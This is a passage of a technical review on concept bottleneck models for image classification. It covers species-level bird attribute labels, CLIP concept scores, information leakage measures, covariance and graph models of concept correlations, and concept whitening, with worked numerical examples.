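| CUB birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |

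On the birds, it makes almost no difference which part the mask covers. For example, the predicted tail colour stays the same when a mask hides the tail. Raman and colleagues note that some photographs in CUB do not show the tail, so a predictor has to infer its colour from the rest of the bird to match the label.

They recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models, partly because disruptive changes were harder to find for these models. The masking results do not support this advice for CUB. Both models responded less than the standard model to masks elsewhere, but they also responded less to masks on the concept itself, so their scores depended even less on the visible attribute. On the triangles and squares, the standard model responded mainly to the right region, while both alternatives responded almost equally to the right and wrong regions.

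Their advice to train on many combinations of concepts has better support. In the comparison of images that share a concept, training on half of the available combinations rather than a quarter reduced the variation in the concept's score, to 0.06 on synthetic images and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. But on CUB this comparison has the same weakness as the accuracy comparison above, because a network that identifies every species correctly would give consistent scores without looking at the attributes.

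### Labels that belong to the species

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-wide labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found that they agreed in about 82% of cases. Some disagreements occur because the attribute is out of view, others because males and females look different or because the annotator made a mistake. A predictor that followed the annotations of individual photographs would therefore be only about 82% accurate on the species labels. Accuracies of 95% or more suggest that networks are also using the species to predict attributes that aren't visible, although annotators' mistakes exaggerate the gap.

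Saralajew and colleagues then computed each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, which shows where the evidence for the score comes from. When they trained this network on species labels, its scores for head attributes peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but its scores for body attributes peaked near the body in only 18%. The network mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail, probably because the head is the best guide to the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46% and lowered the figure for the head to 59%. The figures for tails and legs were still below 10%.

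A small field of view therefore limits where the evidence can come from, but the labels influence which evidence the network uses. A smaller field of view also reduces concept accuracy, from 95.8% with a network that sees the whole bird to 90.4% with patches of 33 pixels and 76.2% with patches of 9. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) reports on a less severe restriction, which averages the features of a full network within an outline of the relevant part. The resulting certificates, which justify an answer by its concepts, were still wrong 13.8% of the time on concept combinations absent from training.

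Better labels alone do not solve the problem either. Bader and colleagues also trained bottleneck models on annotations of individual photographs, and none of these models detected the new attribute in more than a third of the edited pictures. The attributes remain correlated even with these labels, because a species has much the same combination of attributes in most of its photographs.

### CLIP scores for absent concepts

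Many newer bottleneck models need no concept labels. They use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors. A picture's score for a concept is the similarity between its vector and the vector of a phrase such as "tail".

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether this score depends on the concept being visible. For a concept typical of one class, they compared three groups of images: that class with the concept visible, that class without it, and another class that never has it. On CUB, the average score was 15.58 with the concept visible, 15.61 without it, and 12.73 for the other class. On ImageNet, which contains images of everyday objects, the averages were 19.35, 19.18 and 14.82. Within the typical class, images without the concept had the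 higher average in 40–50% of comparisons, where 50% would be expected if the score were unrelated to the concept's presence. These scores mainly reflect whether the image belongs to a class that usually has the concept.

CLIP and similar models did better than this on the edited birds, perhaps because they only had to choose among alternatives such as different crown colours. In Bader and colleagues' tests, these models picked the new attribute in 39–47% of pictures but still picked the removed one in 18–27%. Random choice would pick each about 9% of the time, and people picked the removed attribute in under 3% of pictures.

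Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues propose splitting the CLIP score into contributions from each patch of the image and keeping only those that come from the concept itself rather than its surroundings. They report that bottleneck models built this way lose little accuracy. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found in *CHOQOLATE* that CLIP's score for a cat's tail is high even on pictures that show only the face, because it rises and falls with the scores for hair and muzzle. Their method merges such scores into a single unit, rather than separating them, and shows the user all the concepts in it. The user can then see which concepts are mixed, but can no longer get a score for the tail alone.

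### Class labels as instruments

*Debiasing Concept Bottleneck Models with Instrumental Variables* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses errors caused by a photograph's context. In one CUB photograph, the colour of the surroundings and reflections apparently led an annotator to mark a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, although the species' average rating for a green back is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The light affects both the pixels and the label, so a network trained on such examples can learn to predict a green back from green surroundings.

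Their remedy borrows from causal statistics. An instrumental variable is one that correlates with the quantity of interest but is independent of the hidden factor that distorts it. Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label, here the species, as the instrument. They assume that the species y determines the true concept d up to random noise ε, and that a hidden context u adds its own effect to the annotation c:

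d = f(y) + ε

c = d + h(u)

Both d and u influence the image. If u and ε are independent of the species, averaging the annotations within a species gives

E[c | y] = f(y) + constant

The method replaces each annotation with the average for its species, so the context contributes the same amount to every species and no longer affects the differences between them. It then trains a network to predict these averages from the photographs and predicts the species from the network's outputs. For the cormorant's green back, the trained network predicted 0.11.

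In simulations that matched these assumptions, the method recovered the true concepts better than ordinary training did. As the data grew, recovery became perfect if the context and the class affected the concepts along orthogonal directions. On CUB, the correct species was among the network's top five predictions 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. The correlation between the concept predictions and the species averages also rose, from 0.406 to 0.508, but this is weak evidence of less bias because the method trains the network to match those averages.

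The assumption that context is independent of species is doubtful for birds, because different species live in different habitats. Suppose reflections from water lead annotators to wrongly report a green back in 30% of photographs taken over water, and that 90% of cormorant photographs but only 10% of sparrow photographs are taken over water. The error raises the average green-back label by 0.27 for cormorants and 0.03 for sparrows. Averaging does not remove the 0.24 difference, and the network learns it as a property of cormorants.

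The method also cannot remove correlations that come from differences between species. The covariance of two concepts is the sum of variation within species and variation between them, and averaging removes only the first. Suppose attributes A and B each appear in 80% of one species' photographs and 20% of another's, independently of each other within each species. With equal numbers of photographs, the labels correlate at 0.36. After averaging, both attributes have the value 0.8 for the first species and 0.2 for the second, so their correlation is 1 and a network trained on these averages cannot learn A and B separately.

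Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable because Bahadori and Heckerman used 312 attributes but only 200 species. The species averages can vary along at most 199 independent directions, so at least 113 of the averaged attributes are weighted sums of the others plus a constant.

They did their own averaging, starting from the annotations of individual photographs. The usual CUB labels have already been averaged in a similar way, since Koh and colleagues' majority vote is equivalent to averaging within a species and rounding the result. If the averages in the example were rounded, A and B would again have identical labels. Such averaging can correct the errors of an annotator misled by green light, but it also produces the labels from which Saralajew and colleagues' network learned to use the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail.

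Separating two attributes that a species always combines requires changing one of them within the species while leaving the other alone. The edited birds in *SUB* come close to this, because a blue jay with a yellow crown is otherwise still a blue jay. Bader and colleagues used those pictures only for testing, so it is still unknown whether training on them would teach a network to look at the crown.

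## Bird attributes in concept bottleneck models: hidden extra information or openly modelled correlations

The second half of a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor, chooses a bird's species from the attribute scores alone. Even a score that comes from the right part of the photograph can mislead. A bird either has black wings or does not, but its score for black wings can take any value between 0 and 1. Differences in that score can carry information unrelated to wings, which the label predictor can use. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

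### Training methods and kinds of score

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from photographs and attribute labels, the label predictor learns from the true attribute labels, and the two work together only on new photographs. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

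species loss + λ × (sum of the attribute losses)

where a small λ gives priority to the species.

Only joint training rewards the concept predictor for adding information about the species to its scores. In sequential training, the label predictor can still learn to use any such information in the scores. In independent training it cannot, because it receives only zeros and ones during training. The table gives the error rates on CUB.

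| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training removes most of the gap to the ordinary network. Leakage may account for part of this gain, since the attribute predictions improve only slightly, but the error rates alone can't show how much.

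An attribute's score can be hard (0 or 1) or soft, meaning either a probability p or its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. Logits leave the most room for extra information, but they make corrections awkward. When a user corrects an attribute to "present", its probability should be 1, but the logit of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values, or to the 5th percentile for "absent". When they used probabilities instead in the joint model, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

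### What a score of 0.7 or 0.9 can hide

Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose a concept predictor gives "black wings" a score of 0.7 for every crow and 0.9 for every raven. Both scores are above 0.5, so the predictor is right about the wings every time. The label predictor can tell the species apart by computing 10 × (score − 0.8), which is +1 for ravens and −1 for crows. An explanation would list black wings with a weight of +10 in favour of "raven", although wing colour does not distinguish the two species.

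A correction then makes the model's prediction worse. If a user confirms that a crow has black wings by setting the score to 1, the result rises from −1 to +2 and the model classifies the crow as a raven. Koh and colleagues found a milder case with knee X-rays. In a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted clinical ratings with the true ones slightly increased the error in the arthritis grade.

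The extra information can also concern another attribute. Let a be 1 if a bird has black wings and 0 if not, and let b do the same for a long tail. Suppose the score for black wings is 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2b:

| Bird | Score for black wings |
|---|---|
| Black wings, long tail | 0.9 |
| Black wings, short tail | 0.7 |
| Other wings, long tail | 0.3 |
| Other wings, short tail | 0.1 |

Again, every score is on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose the score for a long tail is exactly b, and the species depends only on the wings. To recover a, the label predictor has to compute

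1.67 × (wing score) − 0.33 × (tail score) − 0.17

The long tail gets a negative weight because this cancels the tail information in the wing score. The species has nothing to do with the tail, although the negative weight makes a long tail look like evidence against it. Neither weight can be read as the effect of its attribute.

The crow and raven scores leak the class label, and the wing score in the table leaks another concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls these task leakage and inter-concept leakage. The two can overlap. If tail length differs between species, information about the tail is also information about the species. But task leakage need not involve any listed concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score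 for "young" because the name helps predict "male".

### Measuring leakage of the class label

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as surplus accuracy, the amount by which a model beats the best possible classifier that uses only the true concepts. If crows and ravens are equally common and the only concept is "black wings", the best classifier is right 50% of the time. The model above is right every time, so its surplus is 50 percentage points. This measure is easy to interpret, but it can miss leakage, because a model that uses the true concepts poorly and makes up the difference with leaked information has no surplus.

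Measures based on mutual information avoid this problem. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) takes the information a concept's score gives about the class and subtracts the information the true concept gives. For the crows and ravens, the score gives one bit and the true concept gives none. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead measures how much information all the scores together add about the class once all the true concepts are known.

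A low leakage score does not guarantee a sound explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four types of model and found almost no leakage of either kind in an energy-based bottleneck. That model predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so putting extra information into the concepts would not have improved its predictions. For the same reason, its concept scores did not explain its answers. An ordinary bottleneck leaked less than a concept embedding or probabilistic model on both measures, although the comparison used only one training run of each.

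### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, propose a measure of leakage between concepts. For every pair of concepts i and j, they train a small non-linear network to predict the true label of concept j from the model's score for concept i, and record its AUROC on test data. These values form a k × k matrix, π(scores, labels), for k concepts. They then repeat the procedure with the true label of concept i in place of its score, which gives a second matrix, π(labels, labels). The oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two:

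OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(scores, labels) − π(labels, labels)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two AUROC values between 0.5 and 1 differ by at most 0.5, so the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The second matrix is needed because correlated concepts predict each other even when nothing leaks. In the 100-image example, where A and B correlate at 0.6, 80% of the images with B show A and 20% of those without B do. The true label of A therefore predicts B with an AUROC of 0.8, and so would a perfect score for A. A measure with a baseline of 0.5 would wrongly count this as leakage. If A's score instead takes the four values in the wing table, it reveals B completely, and its AUROC for B is 1. If the score for B is perfect, the matrices differ only in this entry, by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the OIS is 0.2. With balanced labels, the same scores would give an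 OIS of 0.5, because the true label of A would then carry no information about B.

This example also shows why the small networks have to be non-linear. B is present at scores of 0.3 and 0.9 but absent at 0.1 and 0.7, so no single threshold separates the two groups.

The baseline counts any correlation in the test labels as legitimate, which is a drawback when the correlation is spurious. A predictor that detects only A and gives B the same score has an OIS of 0.71 when the labels are balanced. If the labels correlate at 0.95, its OIS is only about 0.035, although it still has no detector for B. A low OIS is therefore reassuring only if the test images include enough cases in which one concept occurs without the other.

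Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the measure on two sets of artificial scores for five weakly correlated concepts. The first set contained no extra information, while in the second, each score's exact position within a narrow range encoded the other four concepts. The OIS was 0.05 for the first set and 0.23 for the second, while several standard measures of disentanglement hardly differed between the two. By the formula, the second set would have scored about 0.75 if the small networks had recovered all the information in it, so a measured OIS can greatly understate leakage.

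The score did help explain why some corrections fail. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple shapes with independent concepts, one passing on probabilities and the other logits. The models were similarly accurate, but correcting randomly chosen concepts made the first more accurate and the second, which had the higher OIS, much less accurate. Because the two models needed different correction methods, the researchers repeated the comparison with two logit models whose label predictors differed in size. Again, the model that got worse under correction had the higher OIS.

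### Removing the extra information

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy. The crows and ravens then both have a score of 1 for black wings, so the label predictor can't use that score to tell them apart. Rounding doesn't help if the concept predictor infers one attribute from another, since a rounded score can be just as wrong about what is in the photograph.

Some hard models draw zeros and ones at random instead of rounding. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that draws many values from each probability and averages the resulting predictions, which can let leaked information back in. Suppose "black wings" comes out as 1 in 70% of the draws for a crow and 90% for a raven. A label predictor trained on single draws would learn that a bird is a raven with probability 0.56 after a 1 and 0.25 after a 0. The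 average predicted probability of "raven" would then be 0.53 for ravens and 0.47 for crows, which is enough to separate them. The problem shrinks as the concept probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, address the cause in training. Ordinary training requires that each unit of the bottleneck predict its concept, but a unit can meet this requirement while also encoding anything else. Their Minimal CBM adds the reverse requirement, that the concept predict the unit. For a concept that is present or absent, the target value of the unit is +3 or −3, and training minimises

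species loss + β × (attribute losses) + γ × (squared distances of the units from their targets)

up to a constant factor in the last term. If the scores of 0.7 and 0.9 came from logits, the units would be at 0.85 for crows and 2.2 for ravens. The added term pulls both towards 3, and the difference between them disappears. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small differences harder to exploit. A user who corrects a concept sets its unit to +3 or −3, so there is no need to choose a percentile.

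To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list and measured how much information the bottleneck still contained about them beyond what the listed concepts imply. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the left-out properties, for an ordinary bottleneck and for a Minimal CBM with a high γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain scenes built from a few known factors, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

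| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, Minimal | Correct answers, ordinary | Correct answers, Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the listed concepts were nearly useless for the task, but the ordinary models were almost always right because their units also encoded the withheld properties. A user could not have told from the concept scores what the answers depended on. Removing the leakage eliminated most of the accuracy, but Almudévar and colleagues do not count this as a loss because the listed concepts never justified that accuracy. Accuracy on the listed concepts themselves fell by at most half a percentage point in any dataset.

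The method reduced leakage much less on photographs. Almost all of the leakage remained on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on CUB was within the variation between training runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult on such varied data. Small leakage percentages can also matter more than they seem to. With a low γ, the Minimal CBM on Shapes3D leaked only 2.5% but still answered correctly every time, compared with about 30% of the time once the leakage was gone.

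They also corrected concepts on the three photograph datasets, starting with the least certain predictions. The error of ordinary bottlenecks sometimes rose after several corrections. While some concepts were still uncorrected, Minimal CBMs with a low or medium γ improved the most, except on AwA2, where all the models performed about equally. The OIS also fell as γ increased. With the added term, two units that follow their own concepts exactly still correlate as much as the concepts do, whereas whitening decorrelates the units.

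### Modelling the correlations openly

Even with clean scores, correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck leaves the other scores unchanged. If the user changes "black wings" from absent to present, the score for "black tail" stays the same, although birds with black wings usually have black tails. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the separate scores with a joint distribution. The model predicts a mean for each concept's logit and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together.

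With two concepts, A for black wings and B for black tail, correcting A to a logit of η changes the mean and variance of B to

new mean of B = μ_B + (σ_AB / σ_A²)(η − μ_A)

new variance of B = σ_B² − σ_AB² / σ_A²

Here μ_A and μ_B are the predicted means, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, and σ_AB the covariance. Suppose the means for one photograph are −1 for A and −0.5 for B, both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.6. At these means, the probability is 27% for black wings and 38% for a black tail. The user says that the wings are black, and the model sets the logit of A to 2.94, a probability of 95%. The mean of B becomes −0.5 + 0.6 × 3.94 = 1.86, so the probability of a black tail rises to 87%. The variance of B falls from 1 to 0.64. If the covariance were zero, the mean and variance of B would not change.

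The size of the update to B depends on how far the model's prediction for A was from the corrected value. If the mean for A had already been 2.5, the same correction would have raised B by only 0.26. Other concepts therefore change most when the prediction error is largest, but a large error may be a sign that the photograph is unusual and the usual correlations do not apply.

Hoffmann and colleagues add such a covariance to an already trained bottleneck model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They compared the resulting model on CUB with an ordinary bottleneck and a stochastic one trained from scratch. The last two columns of the table show accuracy averaged as attributes are corrected, from none to all 112, starting with the most uncertain.

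| Model | Correct species, no corrections | Correct species, average under correction | Correct attributes, average under correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| Stochastic, from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Covariance added later | 68.4% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Added later, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 98.7% |

In the last row, training included random corrections, so the covariance learned to respond to them. The average species error fell from 4.5% to 3.0%. Fitting the covariance without such corrections took 12 minutes, while training a stochastic model from scratch took more than two hours. However, the model trained from scratch was still better for the first few corrections.

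*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph instead of a covariance matrix. Each concept is a node, and the model learns the strengths of the links between nodes during training and uses the same strengths for all images. Before predicting the class, it mixes each concept's score with its neighbours' scores in three successive layers. Suppose concepts A and B have scores of 0.1 and 0.4 and a link of strength 0.5. One layer changes B's score to (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 = 0.3, before a final non-linear step. If the user corrects A's score to 1, B's score becomes (0.4 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.6 instead.

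The graph raised the accuracy of a bottleneck without concept labels from 74.7% to 78.0% on CUB, from 79.0% to 89.3% on flowers and from 77.6% to 78.5% on skin lesions. With concept labels, accuracy on CUB rose from 78.5% to 80.0%. Xu and colleagues also report lower errors after corrections on datasets including birds and chest X-rays.

The graph makes the links between concepts visible, but unlike the covariance, it mixes their scores even when nobody makes a correction. In the example, B's score fell from 0.4 to 0.3 only because A's was low, so B's final score partly measures A. On CUB, the concept AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.683 when Xu and colleagues added the graph to the bottleneck with concept labels. They say they designed the graph to improve class predictions and corrections rather than concept predictions.

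A stochastic bottleneck can remove hidden information and still model correlations, because it can pass only hard concept values to the label predictor while using the covariance to update them. The disagreement is therefore about whether correcting one concept should change the others.

### Whether a correction should spread

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, argue that a model should use the correlations between concepts. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and a person who learns one fact uses it to infer the other. A model that does the same needs fewer corrections, which matters if each one takes a doctor's time. The benefit of joint corrections in the lung failure study mentioned earlier supports their argument.

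Raman and colleagues tested whether models capture such links by using handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour. They checked whether a model's vector for each digit was closest to the vector for its colour. Vectors from a concept embedding model failed this test for 13% of the concepts, which they count as a fault. But the pairing is arbitrary, since red has nothing to do with the digit 2. Erogullari and colleagues, who tied bird beaks to tails in the same arbitrary way, counted similar vectors as the fault. Both judgments are reasonable for their purposes, because a model that has to fill in missing labels in the same dataset should use the pairing, while an explanation of what the model detected should not.

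A learned covariance can mislead the model when the data change. Suppose A and B are each present in half the images, a user corrects A to "present", and the photograph contains no usable evidence about B. A covariance learned at a correlation of 0.6 makes the model predict that B is present too. This prediction is right in 80% of such images if the correlation stays at 0.6, in 50% if it disappears and in 20% if it reverses to −0.6. An ordinary bottleneck would not change its prediction for B. Raman and colleagues also mention that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. That link depends on how a hospital treats its patients, so a correction that helps in one hospital could introduce errors in another.

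A correlation can also change because of something missing from the concept list. *Concept frustration* illustrates this with a traveller on the Earth's surface, who moves further from the South Pole when moving closer to the North Pole. If the traveller can also go underground, where distances along their level are shorter, going deeper brings both poles closer. The negative covariance learned on the surface would then have the wrong sign for changes in depth.

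Most of the evidence on changed correlations concerns backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each CUB species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the three bottleneck models. Each attribute occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, which weakens the link between attribute and background. The bottleneck models still misidentified species about twice as often as on the original photographs, and their attribute errors rose from about 3% to 7%.

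Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such a failure can leave the concept predictions intact. They gave 75% of their pictures of simple shapes a background colour that depended on the class. On test pictures without those colours, a bottleneck trained this way predicted the concepts about as accurately as one trained on the original pictures, but it predicted the class much less accurately and had a higher OIS. The label predictor had apparently learned to rely on colour information hidden in the concept scores, although the true concepts were enough to determine the class.

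Neither experiment changed how the concepts correlate, and neither included a learned covariance or graph. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only on CUB, whose species-wide labels have almost the same correlations in the test images as in the training images, which favours a model that spreads corrections. Xu and colleagues masked or disturbed some of the concept scores and found that the class predictions suffered less when those concepts had links to others. The graph can therefore compensate for missing scores, but the true correlations stayed the same throughout. The edited birds in *SUB* would be a more demanding test. Researchers could correct the crown of a blue jay to yellow and count how many of its other attributes the model then gets wrong.

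Until such results exist, the best argument for modelling correlations openly is that people can inspect and change them. A user can switch off Hoffmann and colleagues' covariance and get exactly the original model's predictions. Refitting the covariance to labels from a new hospital takes little compute. Users can't control leaked information in this way, because nobody knows which part of a score to remove.

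Designers can also decide in advance which links between concepts to allow. Kalampalikis and colleagues let them draw a graph of permitted influences, and the network has no connections outside it. In their graph for predicting a smile, high cheekbones can influence the prediction of narrow eyes, but not the reverse. An expert could include the link between grey wings and grey tails and leave out the one between lesions and support devices. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that choosing links in advance need not reduce accuracy. When they replaced their learned graph with 50 pairs of related concepts suggested by a language model, accuracy on CUB was 77.7%, compared with 77.1% before.

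The control is weaker if the model also contains unnamed variables. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds such variables to capture what the concept list omits, and includes them in the covariance. Correcting "black wings" then changes both the correlated named attributes and the unnamed variables. The user can check whether a black tail is a sensible consequence, but cannot check the changes to the unnamed variables.

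## Concept whitening: decorrelating a layer during training

Concept whitening removes every correlation from a layer while the network trains, whereas a learned covariance or graph keeps the correlations between concepts and shows them to the user. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers. The goal was a layer in which one axis stands for "airplane" and another for "bed", so nobody has to fit concept vectors afterwards.

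They object to fitting vectors after training on geometric grounds. If all of a layer's activations lie far from the origin, the directions from the origin to any two concepts are nearly the same. If the activations form a long, narrow cloud, the vectors to two separate groups in it can still have a large dot product. Centring the activations solves only the first problem. Whitening also solves the second by making the cloud spread equally in every direction.

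### Whitening and rotation

A concept whitening module replaces one of the network's batch normalisation layers. Batch normalisation centres and rescales each activation separately but leaves the correlations between activations in place. Let Z be a matrix with one column of activations per image, μ the mean column and Σ the covariance matrix. The module first computes

ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ**1**ᵀ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

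and **1** is a column of ones. Every axis of the result has a variance of 1, and no two axes correlate. Many matrices W have this effect, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to line up the axes with concepts. The user supplies nⱼ example images of each concept j, with activations Zⱼ, and the module looks for a matrix Q with columns q₁, q₂, … that maximises

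Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) qⱼᵀ ψ(Zⱼ)**1**, subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term is the average score of a concept's examples on that concept's own axis. The constraint keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1, so scores on different axes remain uncorrelated. Axes without an assigned concept can carry other information the network uses.

Training alternates between two goals. The network learns its ordinary task for 20 batches while Q stays fixed. Then one update moves Q towards the concept examples and keeps it orthogonal, while everything else stays fixed. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the training images need no concept labels.

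### The scene-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues inserted the module into four networks already trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, and trained each network for one more pass through the data. Each run used three concepts chosen at random from 80 kinds of object, with images of the objects cropped from the everyday scenes in COCO.

| Network | Correct scene, original | Correct scene, with concept whitening |
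|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Adding the module barely reduces accuracy, which is unsurprising because whitening and rotation by themselves discard no information. This result doesn't show that the axes are correctly named.

Chen and colleagues measured how well the module separates concepts by training it in ResNet18 with seven concepts and comparing the representations of the concepts' example images. The last column gives the similarity between different concepts divided by the similarity within each concept.

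| Layer | Average cosine between concepts | Relative to cosine within concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation, also trained to classify the concepts | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The middle row is the most informative because it shows that training the axes to recognise the concepts hardly separated them. This agrees with the earlier finding that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good direction. The low cosines in the last row are harder to interpret because whitening pushes representations apart in general. The two figures in that row imply an average cosine of only about 0.14 between images of the same concept, compared with about 0.79 under batch normalisation.

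They also used AUROC to measure how well the axes for 14 concepts distinguish each concept from the other 79. The axes generally did better than vectors from TCAV or a related method, and better than the best single unit of an ordinary network. The comparison favours whitening somewhat, because the TCAV vectors were trained to distinguish an object from random scene photographs, while the test was to distinguish it from other objects. The examples were also cropped around a single object, which removes much of its usual surroundings.

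In the experiments, a photograph of a sunset shows the effect of a correlated concept. It ranks low on the "airplane" axis when the module sits in an early layer but higher when the module sits deeper. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may be using the sky to detect airplanes. They acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky". They propose grouping related concepts into topics and decorrelating only the topics from one another, but they didn't test this.

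### The 100 images after whitening

The 100-image example shows why the requirement is too strong. The labels A and B correlate at 0.6, and the representation z = a·u + b·v already keeps them on separate orthogonal directions. In these coordinates, the covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. The symmetric matrix that whitens it has 1.19 on its diagonal and −0.40 elsewhere, so the two new axes are

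A's axis = 1.19a − 0.40b

B's axis = 1.19b − 0.40a

If the examples of each concept are all the images that show it, no further rotation brings the axes closer to the concepts.

| Images | a | b | A's axis | B's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1 | +1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| 40 | −1 | −1 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

The axes are uncorrelated with each other, but A's axis has a correlation of 0.32 with B. An image with A alone scores twice as high on this axis as an image with both concepts, so anyone who names the axis from its top images sees A without B. On a balanced set of images, the correlation with B becomes −0.32, because the axis subtracts a fixed amount of B that is right only for the original data.

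The error is unavoidable. Two axes that measured A and B exactly would have a correlation of 0.6, as a and b do, but whitening makes the axes uncorrelated. At most one axis can therefore be exact. If the first axis is a, the second has to be (b − 0.6a)/0.8, which has a correlation of only 0.8 with b.

If each list of scores is a vector with one entry per image, the correlation between two centred lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The labels for A and B are 53 degrees apart and uncorrelated axes are 90 degrees apart, so the errors of the two axes must add up to at least 37 degrees. The table shows the results when both axes share this minimum error equally.

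| Correlation of A and B | Axis with its own concept | Axis with the other concept | Share of a pure A score carried by B's axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 43% |

The last column concerns a class score that depends only on A. At a correlation of 0.6, later layers can still compute this score as 0.95 times A's axis plus 0.32 times B's axis, so task performance does not suffer, but the explanation becomes misleading. Chen and colleagues measure a concept's importance by shuffling the values on its axis among the images and checking how much the loss grows. Shuffling the values on B's axis would distort this class score and make B look important, even though the score does not depend on B.

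More training cannot remove the error, because the module whitens whatever the earlier layers compute. The limit applies to methods that make scores uncorrelated, not to those that make directions orthogonal, so the penalty that Erogullari and colleagues place on overlapping vectors could in principle still return u and v.

### Later results on concept whitening

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept whitening with other methods using their oracle impurity score, which measures leakage between concepts. Concept whitening learns from labelled examples, but its concept representations were at least as impure as those of methods that use no concept labels. Ordinary bottleneck models had the purest representations. The whitened representation was less pure when it kept each concept's full activation map than when the map was reduced to one number.

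In the 100-image example, whitening itself creates such impurity. The original scores z·u and z·v have an oracle impurity score of 0. After whitening, A's axis takes a different value in each of the four rows, so a small non-linear network can predict B from it perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 instead of the 0.8 that A's true label allows. The same holds for predicting A from B's axis, and the oracle impurity score rises to 0.28. Uncorrelated scores can therefore leak more information about each other's concepts than correlated ones. This can't fully explain the measured impurity, because concept whitening also did poorly on datasets whose concepts were independent.

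Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also object to the goal of decorrelation. Many older measures of representation quality give higher scores to representations with uncorrelated units, but the true labels of real datasets such as CUB are correlated and would score poorly.

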